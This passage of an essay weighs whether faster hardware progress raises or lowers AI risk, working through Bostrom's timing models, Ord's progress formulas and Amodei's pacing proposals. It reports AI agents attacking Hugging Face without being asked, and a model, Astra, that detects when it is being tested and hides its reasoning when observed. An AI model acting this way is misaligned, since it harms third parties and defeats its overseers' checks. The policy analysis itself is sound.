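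Amodei then argues that the filter is probably not AI of the kind Bostrom fears. An AI that destroyed its makers and reorganised the matter of other star systems would be just as visible as its makers would have been. If something stops nearly every civilisation at around our stage, it probably does so before such an AI exists. On this argument, we should be more worried about other dangers, including ones nobody has thought of, and somewhat less worried about AI.

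Some participants in the reading group doubted this because an AI could destroy all life on its planet and never leave, in which case AI could be the filter. Another participant pointed out that the known dangers, even combined, don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which makes it more likely that the filter is behind us.

The argument is a better reason to distrust low estimates of unknown dangers than to hurry. In the example where ten years of preparation lower the risk of the transition by two percentage points, hurrying is safer only if waiting carries a risk above about 0.22% a year, or 20% a century. That is more than twice Ord's total for dangers other than AI. Amodei adds that the filter suggests AI is harder to build than people think. If so, a little more hardware probably brings AI forward by less, which reduces both the harm Bostrom expects and any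 benefit from hurrying. She thought Bostrom's conclusion was probably right.

Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student working on AI safety, thought that faster AI progress might leave society less prepared, according to Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), a summary of a conversation with him. He thought other considerations offset this, such as the possibility of using AI to deal with other existential risks, and he was highly uncertain about the overall effect. He was talking about AI progress in general, so his remarks apply to hardware only to the extent that it speeds up that progress.

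His point matters most for dangerous technologies that don't exist yet. If people learn to make extremely lethal pathogens before they have powerful AI, they have to get through both transitions without its help. If a well-controlled AI comes first, it might make the second transition much safer. Bostrom accepted this in the same chapter and thought that the order in which technologies arrive can matter more than their dates. This counts against slowing hardware in particular, because that would delay AI while much of biology advanced at its usual pace.

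But AI can also create these other dangers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists the misuse of AI for bioterrorism among the risks. Getting AI sooner might therefore bring an engineered pandemic closer before AI helped anyone prevent one. Christiano's uncertainty seems reasonable if AI is easy to control, but if it is difficult to control, AI's value as protection against other risks depends on the same preparation that a delay would allow.

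### What people would do with more time

Preparing for AI is partly technical and partly social. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, stresses the social part in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He asks readers to imagine that people in the Middle Ages had rushed to the verge of building general AI. Their institutions would have improved along the way, but they would have missed centuries of political and philosophical learning and so made worse decisions. Tomasik expects that more time now would bring a similar benefit. He thinks a slower, more reflective world would let people with different values find compromises, while a race forces each side to build whatever can win.

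Tomasik also gives reasons why extra years might be wasted or harmful. Political conditions are fairly good by historical standards, and another cold war could make them worse. A cold war might also slow the economy while speeding up research on technologies with military uses. If only careful people slowed down, the least careful could end up ahead. On the whole, he still expects faster hardware to be harmful.

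Some people argue that society will prepare only when it can see the danger, so it is better to develop a technology early, while it is still weak. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Bostrom and Tomasik are sceptical because this reasoning can justify any speed. One can always argue for slowing down to leave time for thought, or for speeding up to make people think.

Dario Amodei made a related point in September 2026, but used it to argue for slowing down at a particular stage. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly. Studying them to learn about the risks of later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026 there was much more to learn from the models, and their behaviour had become more worrying. In July, a swarm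 of agents built by OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if developers used the time to advance alignment, or getting AI systems to act as their makers intend.

In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder wants more time for public debate and for work on alignment, testing, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and running AI companies more reliably. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds problems that remain even if alignment succeeds, including how to stop whoever controls superintelligence from seizing power, and what rights digital beings should have. It argues for preparing in advance because AI could speed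 up change so much that ordinary politics would have no time to respond.

If two more years cut the risk of the transition from 10% to 5%, the reduction would be 2.5 percentage points per year, about 30 times the minimum that would justify a delay on Ord's figures. The halving is an illustration, because Amodei gives no number for how far the risk would fall.

His critics mostly think he asks for too little. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland therefore favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and then seeking an international agreement. His view is compatible with the first two years being very useful, and it supports Bostrom's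 premise that preparation needs time.

It is harder to say whether the extra time would reduce the danger or only postpone it. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver has to stop, since slowing down isn't enough. But a slower driver has longer to notice the edge, so the comparison supports stopping only if the fog is too thick for that to help. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives a reason to think extra time might not help. In *The Curve Bends You*, he describes the AI companies' plan as fixing the everyday faults of current models and then having those models work out how to align their successors. He considers this close to the worst possible plan, because mistakes would grow from one generation to the next. If he is right, giving the companies more time to carry it out may achieve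 little, although the time could still help people find a better plan.

The measures under discussion would also provide much less than a year. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but called for developers to slow down. He proposed, among other measures, that developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later ones. Lifland projected the effect of applying this wait to every improvement from January 2027.

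| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026) calls this offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Even if a year were worth 2.5 percentage points, two months would be worth only about 0.4.

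According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, no company wants to slow down first, because its rivals would release better models and win its customers and researchers. If chips improved more slowly everywhere, AI developers could gain time without any of them having to go first. But Amodei's estimate depends on developers using that time for safety, and slower chips wouldn't make them do so. They might work on more efficient software instead. Safety researchers also need computing power to test and examine models, and they would be able to afford less of it.

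A lasting slowdown in hardware progress would be more useful than a one-time delay, because it would also lengthen the period between the first informative models and the first very dangerous ones. If hardware improved half as fast and nothing else contributed to AI progress, that period might last four years instead of two. Other things do contribute, so the real gain would be smaller. If slower hardware had only moved the whole history of AI back by five years, people would have waited longer for models worth studying, and by Amodei's reasoning they would have gained little.

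Delay also has drawbacks for people alive now. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion of Amodei's first essay, raised the possibility that an eighteen-month pause might delay cancer cures. From the impersonal perspective, a pause of that length is easy to justify if it noticeably lowers the risk of extinction, but it is harder to justify to someone who would die waiting. Bostrom has since analysed the timing of superintelligence from the point of view of existing people, in a paper that Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls a striking evolution in his thinking.

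### Methods that people understand less well

Bostrom's argument about brute force would apply even if AI arrived on the same date. A developer with little computation has to understand a problem well enough to solve it efficiently, but one with abundant computation can search through an enormous number of possible programs and keep whatever performs best. An extreme example is simulating something like evolution until an intelligent system appears. The developer might then have a working system without knowing what it is trying to do, which Bostrom thought would probably increase the danger.

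In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik doubts that brute force always makes AI harder to control, since the effect depends on how developers use the computing power. Whole brain emulation, which copies a human brain in software, takes vast computing power and little understanding of how thought works, yet the result might be easier to control than a system designed from mathematical principles. Minds that evolved in a simulation might also resemble ours in important ways.

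Bostrom was less optimistic about emulations. *Superintelligence 27* summarises him as saying that a copy good enough to do economically useful work might not be good enough to preserve a person's values, and that human values are often not very nice anyway. An emulation's behaviour would also be harder to predict once someone had modified it. Research on emulation could also produce AI that borrows parts of the brain's design without copying any person. These points weaken Tomasik's example, but his general claim stands, because a system built with little understanding need not have dangerous aims.

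Modern AI gives Bostrom's argument some support. Developers train large neural networks by adjusting billions of numbers until the output improves, and nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. The main ways of checking such systems have become less reliable. According to 80,000 Hours, testers found that Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, detected about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe.

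Still faster hardware would not necessarily make things much worse. AI developers already rely on methods that need a lot of computation, and few would return to hand-written rules if chips stopped improving. Bostrom's argument about brute force was therefore more important in 2014, when better hardware might still have influenced which approach won. Slower hardware progress today would mostly affect the size of the networks and the amount of training. Larger networks may be harder to understand, but interpretability researchers also use computation to study them, so faster hardware could make AI either harder or easier to understand.

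### Smaller and less careful projects

Bostrom also thought that cheap hardware would give small projects a better chance, and that they would be less likely to take safety seriously. Tomasik worries that cheap hardware could draw more parties into an arms race, including extreme groups. Both arguments assume that the price of computation keeps people out, and it plainly does at the frontier of AI.

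Cheaper hardware and better algorithms both reduce the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes two effects of this. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach that level, and the performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level for the same money. Developers with the most computing power therefore tend to discover new capabilities first and can stay ahead even as older capabilities spread.

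If price-performance keeps improving at 49% a year, the recent rate reported by Epoch AI, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $136 million in five years. A group with a budget of $150 million could then afford it, and a company spending $1 billion could use more than seven times as much computation as it could today. Better algorithms would make both effects larger.

Whether the access effect is dangerous depends on the threat. If a certain level of ability is enough to help someone design a biological weapon, every group that reaches that level adds to the risk, even if larger companies have moved on to better models. The exception is when others have built defences in the meantime. But if the danger comes from whichever AI is powerful enough to dominate all the rest, small projects matter much less, because the performance effect helps the leaders stay ahead.

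Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that leading developers should look for dangerous capabilities early and share what they find, so that governments can prepare before those capabilities spread. Faster hardware progress leaves less time for this. If hardware performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, a group spending a tenth as much as the leader would need just under six years to match the leader's present model, counting hardware alone. At 25% a year, it would need a little over ten years. For weapons and other threats with a fixed threshold, this is a better argument against fast hardware progress than Bostrom's general worry about small projects, because it applies even if the largest companies keep their lead.

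Large projects can also be careless. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from one of the richest AI companies, and Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Competition can make large companies less careful. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. If cheaper hardware brings in more competitors, one of them is more likely to release such a system.

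## The case that faster hardware is good because it brings AI sooner

Someone who thinks hardware matters mainly because it affects when powerful AI arrives can still want chips to improve as fast as possible, on the grounds that earlier AI would save lives. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age, and a sufficiently capable AI might find treatments for much of what kills them. It might also help prevent wars and pandemics. Bostrom thought in *Superintelligence* that faster hardware was probably harmful, but he accepted that speed looks better from the person-affecting perspective, which judges outcomes by how they affect people who exist now or will exist whatever we do.

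### Risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) works out what this perspective implies about when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a heart disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive today will die anyway if nothing changes. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some critics use.

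His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *p* of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

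*(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure has little bearing on hardware, because it comes from comparing AI with never having AI, and slower chips would only postpone AI. Similarly, a patient who could have the same operation next year with a better surgeon should compare having it now with having it then, rather than with never having it. Replying to readers in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says it could be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable based on this calculation. He built his later models to address timing.

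### How much safety a year of delay must buy

About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, or roughly 60 million. Suppose that a successful launch saves everyone still alive, a failed one kills everyone, and all lives count equally. The earlier condition for humanity's survival then applies to existing people too, with the yearly death rate *m* in place of the yearly existential risk. Waiting a year saves more of them if, approximately,

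*d > m × (1 − p)*

As before, *p* is the risk from AI and *d* is the amount by which a year of preparation lowers it. When *p* is small, *d* has to be at least about 0.75 percentage points to justify the wait. When *p* is 10%, the minimum falls to 0.68 points, because there is a 10% chance that launching without the wait would not have saved the people who die during it. On Ord's figures, that is about eight times the minimum when the goal is humanity's survival.

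The minimum changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the 10% risk.

| Assumption | Minimum reduction in risk from a year's delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Simple case | 0.68 |
| Other existential risks add 0.09% a year to the danger of waiting | 0.76 |
| Success adds only 20 years to each life | 0.06 |
| Failure kills half of all people, and the rest get the benefits | 1.4 |
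| Failure is as much worse than death as success is better | 0.30 |
| Only a healthy 20-year-old's interests count | 0.06 |
| Only the interests of someone with a 5% yearly risk of death count | 4.7 |
| Future generations together count as much as everyone alive now | 0.34 |

The minimum falls so far in the third row because someone who dies during the delay misses 20 extra years, while the average victim of a failed launch loses 60. The delay also gives everyone another year of life before any failure. This row matters because AI might find cures that take decades to reach most people, or that only rich people can afford.

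The rows for different people show that their interests conflict. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time left to wait. A government that gives priority to the worst-off would therefore accept more risk. One could reply that the young should come first because people past 70 have already had a full life. Bostrom thinks this confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

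Delay can pass this test. In the earlier illustration based on Dario Amodei's essay, two years of work cut the risk from 10% to 5%. That is 2.5 percentage points a year, more than three times the minimum in the simple case. So a person who cares only about people alive today should want a two-year delay if it would reduce the risk that much.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model extends the comparison from one year to any length of delay. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m₁* the rate after a successful one, and suppose that safety work removes a constant proportion *λ* of the remaining risk *P* each year. More waiting raises life expectancy as long as

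*λ × P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁*

The left side is the risk removed by waiting a little longer. The right side is the loss from people dying before a launch that would have saved them, minus a small allowance for the time people live while waiting. Bostrom sets *m₀* at 1/40 and *m₁* at 1/1,400. These values give the following best delays.

| Proportion of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
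|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the risk is high and safety work makes steady, moderate progress. If the work achieves nothing, waiting is pointless, and if it goes very quickly, a short wait is enough.

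Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. In one case, the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries of a long life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is to launch at once. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, and allowing for a mild version of this caution brings the best delay back to 1.1 years, when the risk is still about 18%.

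These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom's rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, is more than three times the actual rate of about 0.75%. He chose it because a constant rate of 2.5% gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But most real deaths come in old age, so his model greatly exaggerates how many people would die in the first few years of a delay. With 0.75% in the same formula, the best delay in the case above rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true figure is somewhat lower, because today's population would age during the delay and its death rate would rise, but it is still a matter of years. Bostrom's basic model therefore makes haste look better than it should for people alive today.

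### Getting to AGI quickly, then pausing

Faster hardware mainly shortens the time before AGI exists. In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates that period from any pause between building AGI and deploying it widely. He expects safety work to speed up once researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. The resulting strategy, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build AGI quickly and then take time before deploying it widely.

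In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk is 20% today. Safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until AGI exists, then removes it at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, before slowing down further. If someone could choose both the arrival date and the length of the pause, the best plan would be to have AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years. This is the closest Bostrom comes to arguing for faster hardware, although he thinks the arrival date is hard to change and the length of the pause probably matters more.

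The table shows the chance that someone alive today survives until the launch and through it in this scenario, at the actual death rate of 0.75%.

| | AGI now | AGI in five years |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Pause of 1.3 years | 88.7% | 87.7% |

Getting AGI five years sooner helps existing people slightly if developers pause, and harms them slightly if they don't. The pause makes a much larger difference, between six and nine percentage points. Faster chips do nothing to bring about a pause, and the 60- to 90-day waiting period Amodei has proposed is far shorter than 1.3 years. On these numbers, someone who wants speed for the sake of people alive today should care more about securing the pause than about improving chips.

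The advantage of getting AI early also depends on the assumed burst of safety progress. Researchers may learn less from a finished system if it can tell when they are testing it, as some current models often can.

### When long lives become likely anyway

The person-affecting argument for speed gets weaker as people's other prospects improve. In a note to *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace agrees that the argument probably favours speeding up many technologies now. But she thinks people who hold the person-affecting view should fear existential risk again once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life through specific technologies.

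Suppose that medical research without superintelligence had a 10% chance of soon giving everyone 1,400 more years of life. The average person could then expect 176 more years (a tenth of 1,400 plus nine-tenths of 40) instead of 40, and would lose over four times as many expected years by dying in an AI catastrophe. Delaying AI would also do less harm, because medicine might save some of the people who would otherwise die during the delay.

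Bostrom accepts this. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI, when the risk could be minimal. He doubts that such a breakthrough is close, because progress in longevity medicine has been slow and new treatments need long trials. One reader objected that he gives no probability for one, even though it could change the best launch date by decades. The objection is fair, since treating slow progress as no progress biases his main results towards launching sooner.

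Grace's reasoning also applies when AI itself is the likely source of longer lives. A healthy 30-year-old who expects AI within 15 years will probably live to see it even if slower hardware delays it by five years. For that person, the main threat to a very long life is that the launch of AI goes wrong.

### AI as protection against other dangers

Speed could also be better from the impersonal perspective, if waiting for AI endangers humanity as a whole. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) shares Christiano's hope that AI could reduce other existential risks, and is especially concerned about synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. He concludes that delaying AI tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks combined, and tends to increase it if the risk from AI is relatively low.

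Comparing the totals is only a rough guide, because a short delay exposes people to a small part of the other dangers. On Ord's figures the totals are nearly equal, yet a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by about 0.08 percentage points. A delay lasting most of the century would have to lower it by much more. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also weighs background risk against the risk of launching, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

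Other dangers carry extra weight from the person-affecting perspective because disasters that humanity would survive also matter. A nuclear war that killed a fifth of all people might barely affect the very long run, but it would be terrible for those alive today. If such a war had a 0.5% chance each year, it would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of dying while people waited for AI. This strengthens the case for speed, though the added risk is small compared with the 0.75% of people who die of ordinary causes each year.

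Faster hardware could also bring forward the dangers that AI itself creates, such as engineered pandemics. It would help with these dangers only if it shortened the period between the arrival of AI that can cause such harm and the arrival of AI that can defend against it. It is unclear whether faster hardware would do this, because both kinds of AI might arrive sooner by the same amount.

### Barnett's case for acceleration

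Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of an AI start-up, argues for faster AI development mainly for the sake of people alive today. He thinks delaying medical progress would gravely harm billions of people, including the parents and friends of those who call for a pause. He rejects the view that the number of possible future people should settle the matter. He says that if more than 10²³ of them count equally, everyone alive today becomes negligible, and he doesn't take seriously a moral theory that implies this.

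Barnett does give the future some weight. He would probably refuse to cure ageing if that meant raising the probability of human extinction by 40 percentage points. He freely admits that his case depends in large part on the risk being low, and he has several reasons for thinking it is:

- He expects AIs whose aims differ from ours to seek legal rights, work and trade within existing institutions, because people and AIs could both gain from trade. He thinks no single AI is likely to become strong enough to overthrow governments by surprise.
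- GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, seemed to him to behave ethically, and he thinks the simplest explanation is that alignment generalises well. People could check a system slightly more capable than themselves, because judging an action is usually easier than coming up with it, and then use that system to help align the next.
- Societies tend to regulate new technologies too much, in his opinion, so further pressure for caution is likely to overshoot.

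He also thinks that AIs with aims of their own would probably be conscious and deserve moral concern. He would therefore see a future partly under their control as less of a loss than someone who cares only about human values would.

GPT-4's apparent good behaviour showed little about how more capable systems would act with more freedom, and OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face. The attack makes low estimates of the risk harder to defend. It was far from an attempt to take over a government, though, so it doesn't refute Barnett's prediction that AIs will mostly work within institutions. Nor does it undermine his separate moral argument, because someone can care mainly about people alive today and still think the risk is high, though that person would often favour delay.

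Barnett's critics also dispute that a delay harms people. One argued that a patient who dies before researchers find a cure has missed a benefit rather than been harmed, and that nobody would blame a scientist who retired a year before discovering it. Barnett answered that a government that forbids research is more like someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head. If he is right, the method of slowing hardware matters as well as the effect, because a government that bans chip research blocks people who would have gone ahead, while one that stops funding it only declines to help.

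### Future people and irreversible mistakes

The most common objection to the person-affecting case is that it leaves out nearly everyone who could ever live. Bostrom agrees that this is a serious limit. He says he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more complex view. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

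A small concern for future generations considerably delays the launch dates in Bostrom's basic model. One reader reproduced the model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the launch moves from eight months away to 11 years away. Existing people would still expect to live 1,008 more years, down from 1,120. Every launch date in the model was delayed by at least four years.

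Readers of the paper disagreed about how many people would accept that trade. Some argued that people alive today care a great deal about their descendants and about humanity's survival, so a theory that counts only their own years of life gets their interests wrong. Others pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. This is decent evidence that few people make the distant future their top priority, but the reader's calculation requires only that they give it modest weight.

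Another objection is that extinction is permanent, while people can end a delay whenever they like. In the person-affecting calculation, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a randomly chosen tenth of the population. Most people would think the first much worse, since survivors of the second could carry on and learn from what happened. Defenders of speed reply that death is just as permanent for someone who dies during a delay. Bostrom adds that a pause could become a permanent ban, which would lose the benefits.

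Because failure is permanent, developers have a particularly good reason to wait when waiting brings information. Bostrom models this by letting developers run periodic safety tests and decide after each one whether to launch. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 1.3 to 3.2 years after AGI becomes available and cuts the average risk from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it brings the launch forward by about two years, because good results give developers confidence sooner. Both outcomes require developers to act on a bad result. Faster hardware could make that harder if it lets competitors catch up more quickly.

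Most people now alive would also live to see a later launch. If 0.75% of them died each year, about 93% would still be alive after a ten-year delay, or slightly fewer once ageing is counted. The other 7%, nearly 600 million people, would have died. In the simple case with a 10% risk, the benefit to existing people would still justify the delay if it brought the risk down to about 3%. For them, a delay of more than about 14 years would not be justified even if it eliminated the risk.

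## The case that the overall speed of progress matters little in the long run

Paul Christiano has argued that the overall speed of progress has little effect on the long-run future, because people living a hundred thousand years from now would probably have the same technology either way. A ten-year delay to AI would matter much less to them than to the nearly 600 million people who would die during it, for whom it would matter a great deal. If he is right, most of the direct benefits of better hardware are temporary, and so are most of the losses from a slowdown.

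### Why progress has to level off

In *How useful is “Progress”?*, Christiano (2013) argued that faster progress gets humanity to the same place sooner, which does little good for anyone who isn't in a hurry. A year later he wrote a fuller version in reply to the common argument that, because science, technology and economic growth have improved people's lives for centuries, speeding them up will probably keep doing good.

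He accepts the history but thinks we know what explains it. Better technology improves people's lives while they have it, and it helps them develop still better technology the following year. We can therefore ask how long this process can go on, instead of assuming that progress and better lives will always go together.

Economic growth can't continue at its recent pace for most of humanity's possible future. Christiano cites a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson, and a simplified version leads to the same conclusion. If the economy grew by only 0.03% a year, roughly a hundredth of its recent rate, output would rise by a factor of about 10¹³⁰ in a million years. The Milky Way contains about 10⁶⁸ atoms, so each atom would have to produce about 10⁶² times as much as the whole world does today. Growth may last a very long time, but it must eventually become extremely slow.

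After that, people live on a plateau. Someone born half a million years from now has the same life whether humanity reached the plateau in 3000 or 3100. Christiano imagines magically replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People would have had a much better nineteenth century, but everything since would have happened 100 years earlier.

### Dangers of our own making

Speed could still matter permanently if humanity has to survive something terrible before reaching the plateau, because better technology might help people cope. Christiano replies that people create almost all the problems that could permanently change humanity's future. Faster progress therefore brings dangers forward almost as quickly as it brings the tools for dealing with them. If engineered pathogens became easy to make in 2050 and a good defence arrived in 2060, moving both five years earlier would still leave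 people exposed for ten years, from 2045 to 2055.

Fast progress might also make a society work better, so that it handles each danger more sensibly. Christiano finds this interesting but speculative. He points out that a society at a given level of development has much the same resources whether it took 50 years or 60 to get there, so any lasting benefit has to come from the speed itself.

He says his argument is not about AI and that he could have made it just as well in 1500. He also thinks progress is enormously valuable to people alive today and to the next few generations, and that society greatly underestimates these benefits. They would probably be the main concern of an altruist who cared only about the next 100 years, and perhaps even the next 500. He calls the disagreement painful because slower growth would harm people now and their children and grandchildren. His conclusion is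 meant for people who take something close to the impersonal perspective.

### Shifting the whole curve earlier

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord analyzes speeding up progress mathematically and finds that it could make the future worse overall. He draws a curve of humanity's value over time. Its height is the value per year, which could include happiness, knowledge or anything else worth adding up, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. An advancement shifts the curve to the left, so humanity reaches every level of development a little earlier.

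Let *v₀* be the value of a year now, *vₑ* the value of a year at the end of humanity's existence, and *δt* the length of the advancement in years. If humanity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because the sun burns out, the advancement removes a short period at today's level and adds an equally long one at the final level. The gain is approximately

*(vₑ − v₀) × δt*

If the end moves forward with progress, perhaps because people eventually invent something that kills them, the advancement still removes the period at today's level but adds nothing. The change is then

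*−v₀ × δt*

This is a loss as long as life today is worth having. Ord compares it to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

The table applies his formulas to an example in which a year is worth 1 today. A year's value rises steadily to 10 over the next thousand years, then stays there until humanity ends after a million years.

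| Change | Gain if the end date is fixed | Gain if the end moves with progress |
|---|---|---|
| All progress happens one year earlier | 9 | −1 |
| All progress is 1% faster for ever | About 45 | About −99,000 |
| Humanity is one percentage point more likely to survive a danger now | About 100,000 | About 100,000 |

The figures in the top row do not depend on how long humanity lasts. If the plateau lasted a billion years instead of a million, both would stay the same, while the value of surviving would be about a thousand times larger. For a future of a million years, Ord calculates that advancing all progress by a year is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving near-term dangers. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve, since advancing all progress by a year might take as much effort as everyone alive puts in over a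 year.

The same comparison gives a rough idea of how much hardware's economic benefits matter in the long run. Halving hardware's contribution to growth for ten years would leave output 1% to 2% lower, which is six months to a year of growth at 2% a year. Even if this delayed every other kind of progress by a full year, avoiding the delay would be worth only as much as raising the chance of survival by about one in a million. The delay would matter more if the future were much shorter. The economist Tyler Cowen has guessed that advanced civilisation will last only another 600 or 700 years. Over 700 years, and with similar assumptions about the plateau, bringing progress forward by a year would be worth as much as raising the chance of survival by about 0.14 percentage points, which is enough to compete with many efforts to reduce risk.

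Whether an advancement does any good depends on how humanity ends. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) counts asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes among the ends whose timing doesn't depend on the speed of progress. Nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow decline into bureaucracy or decadence would probably come sooner if progress were faster. Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely. He stresses that he isn't arguing against progress, but he objects that its defenders rely on a historical record that cannot settle the matter.

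His formulas also suggest how to defend progress. If the chance of a fixed end date is *q*, an advancement is good on average when

*q × vₑ > v₀*

If the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, a 10% chance that the end date is fixed is enough to justify speeding up progress. Ord considers this a promising way to save the case for progress. The condition is easy to meet for anyone who expects the future to be vastly better than the present.

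Someone who thinks the present is bad overall can reach the same conclusion for a different reason. One reader suggested that the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives, and that further progress will end factory farming. *v₀* would then be negative, so skipping a year at today's level would be a gain. Ord accepts the logic but notes that most enthusiasts for progress would not want to defend it this way.

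### The cost of delay on the largest scale

The largest estimates of the value of faster progress come from the possibility of settling other star systems. In his 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10 billion people, a total of 10²³. If each person lives for a century, every year of delay in settling it means about 10²¹ fewer people ever live.

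Delay loses resources partly because starlight goes unused and partly because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach. Light leaving Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. Light leaving a year later will reach about one light year less far. The volume within reach is proportional to the cube of the distance, so a year's delay loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or three or four galaxies out of roughly 20 billion.

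The loss is therefore huge in absolute terms but a tiny share of what humanity could have. Bostrom himself calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers have since used his phrase for the loss from extinction as well as the loss from delay. The two are easy to confuse, but in this example losing everything is 5.5 billion times as bad as losing a year.

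Christiano gave much the same answer to a reader who pointed out that reaching the plateau a year sooner means an extra year on it. He agreed this is a benefit but said its size is an empirical matter. If a year's delay meant losing a thousandth of the resources within reach, he would have to treat progress as far more important.

This also simplifies the earlier comparison between waiting for AI and hurrying. On Ord's figures, the non-AI dangers of waiting came to about 0.09% a year. The yearly loss of reachable galaxies is about five million times smaller. A long-run argument for faster hardware should therefore rest on the dangers of waiting rather than on the lost galaxies.

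### Clancy's estimate of the returns to science

A funder can't use Ord's formulas to decide whether to speed up research this year. Matt Clancy, an economist who then ran Open Philanthropy's innovation policy programme, built a model to help with that decision. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy 2023) weighs the benefits of science for health and income against the harm that people could do with new biotechnology. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, he said that he had begun by thinking science was obviously good and had been frustrated that others didn't take this as given.

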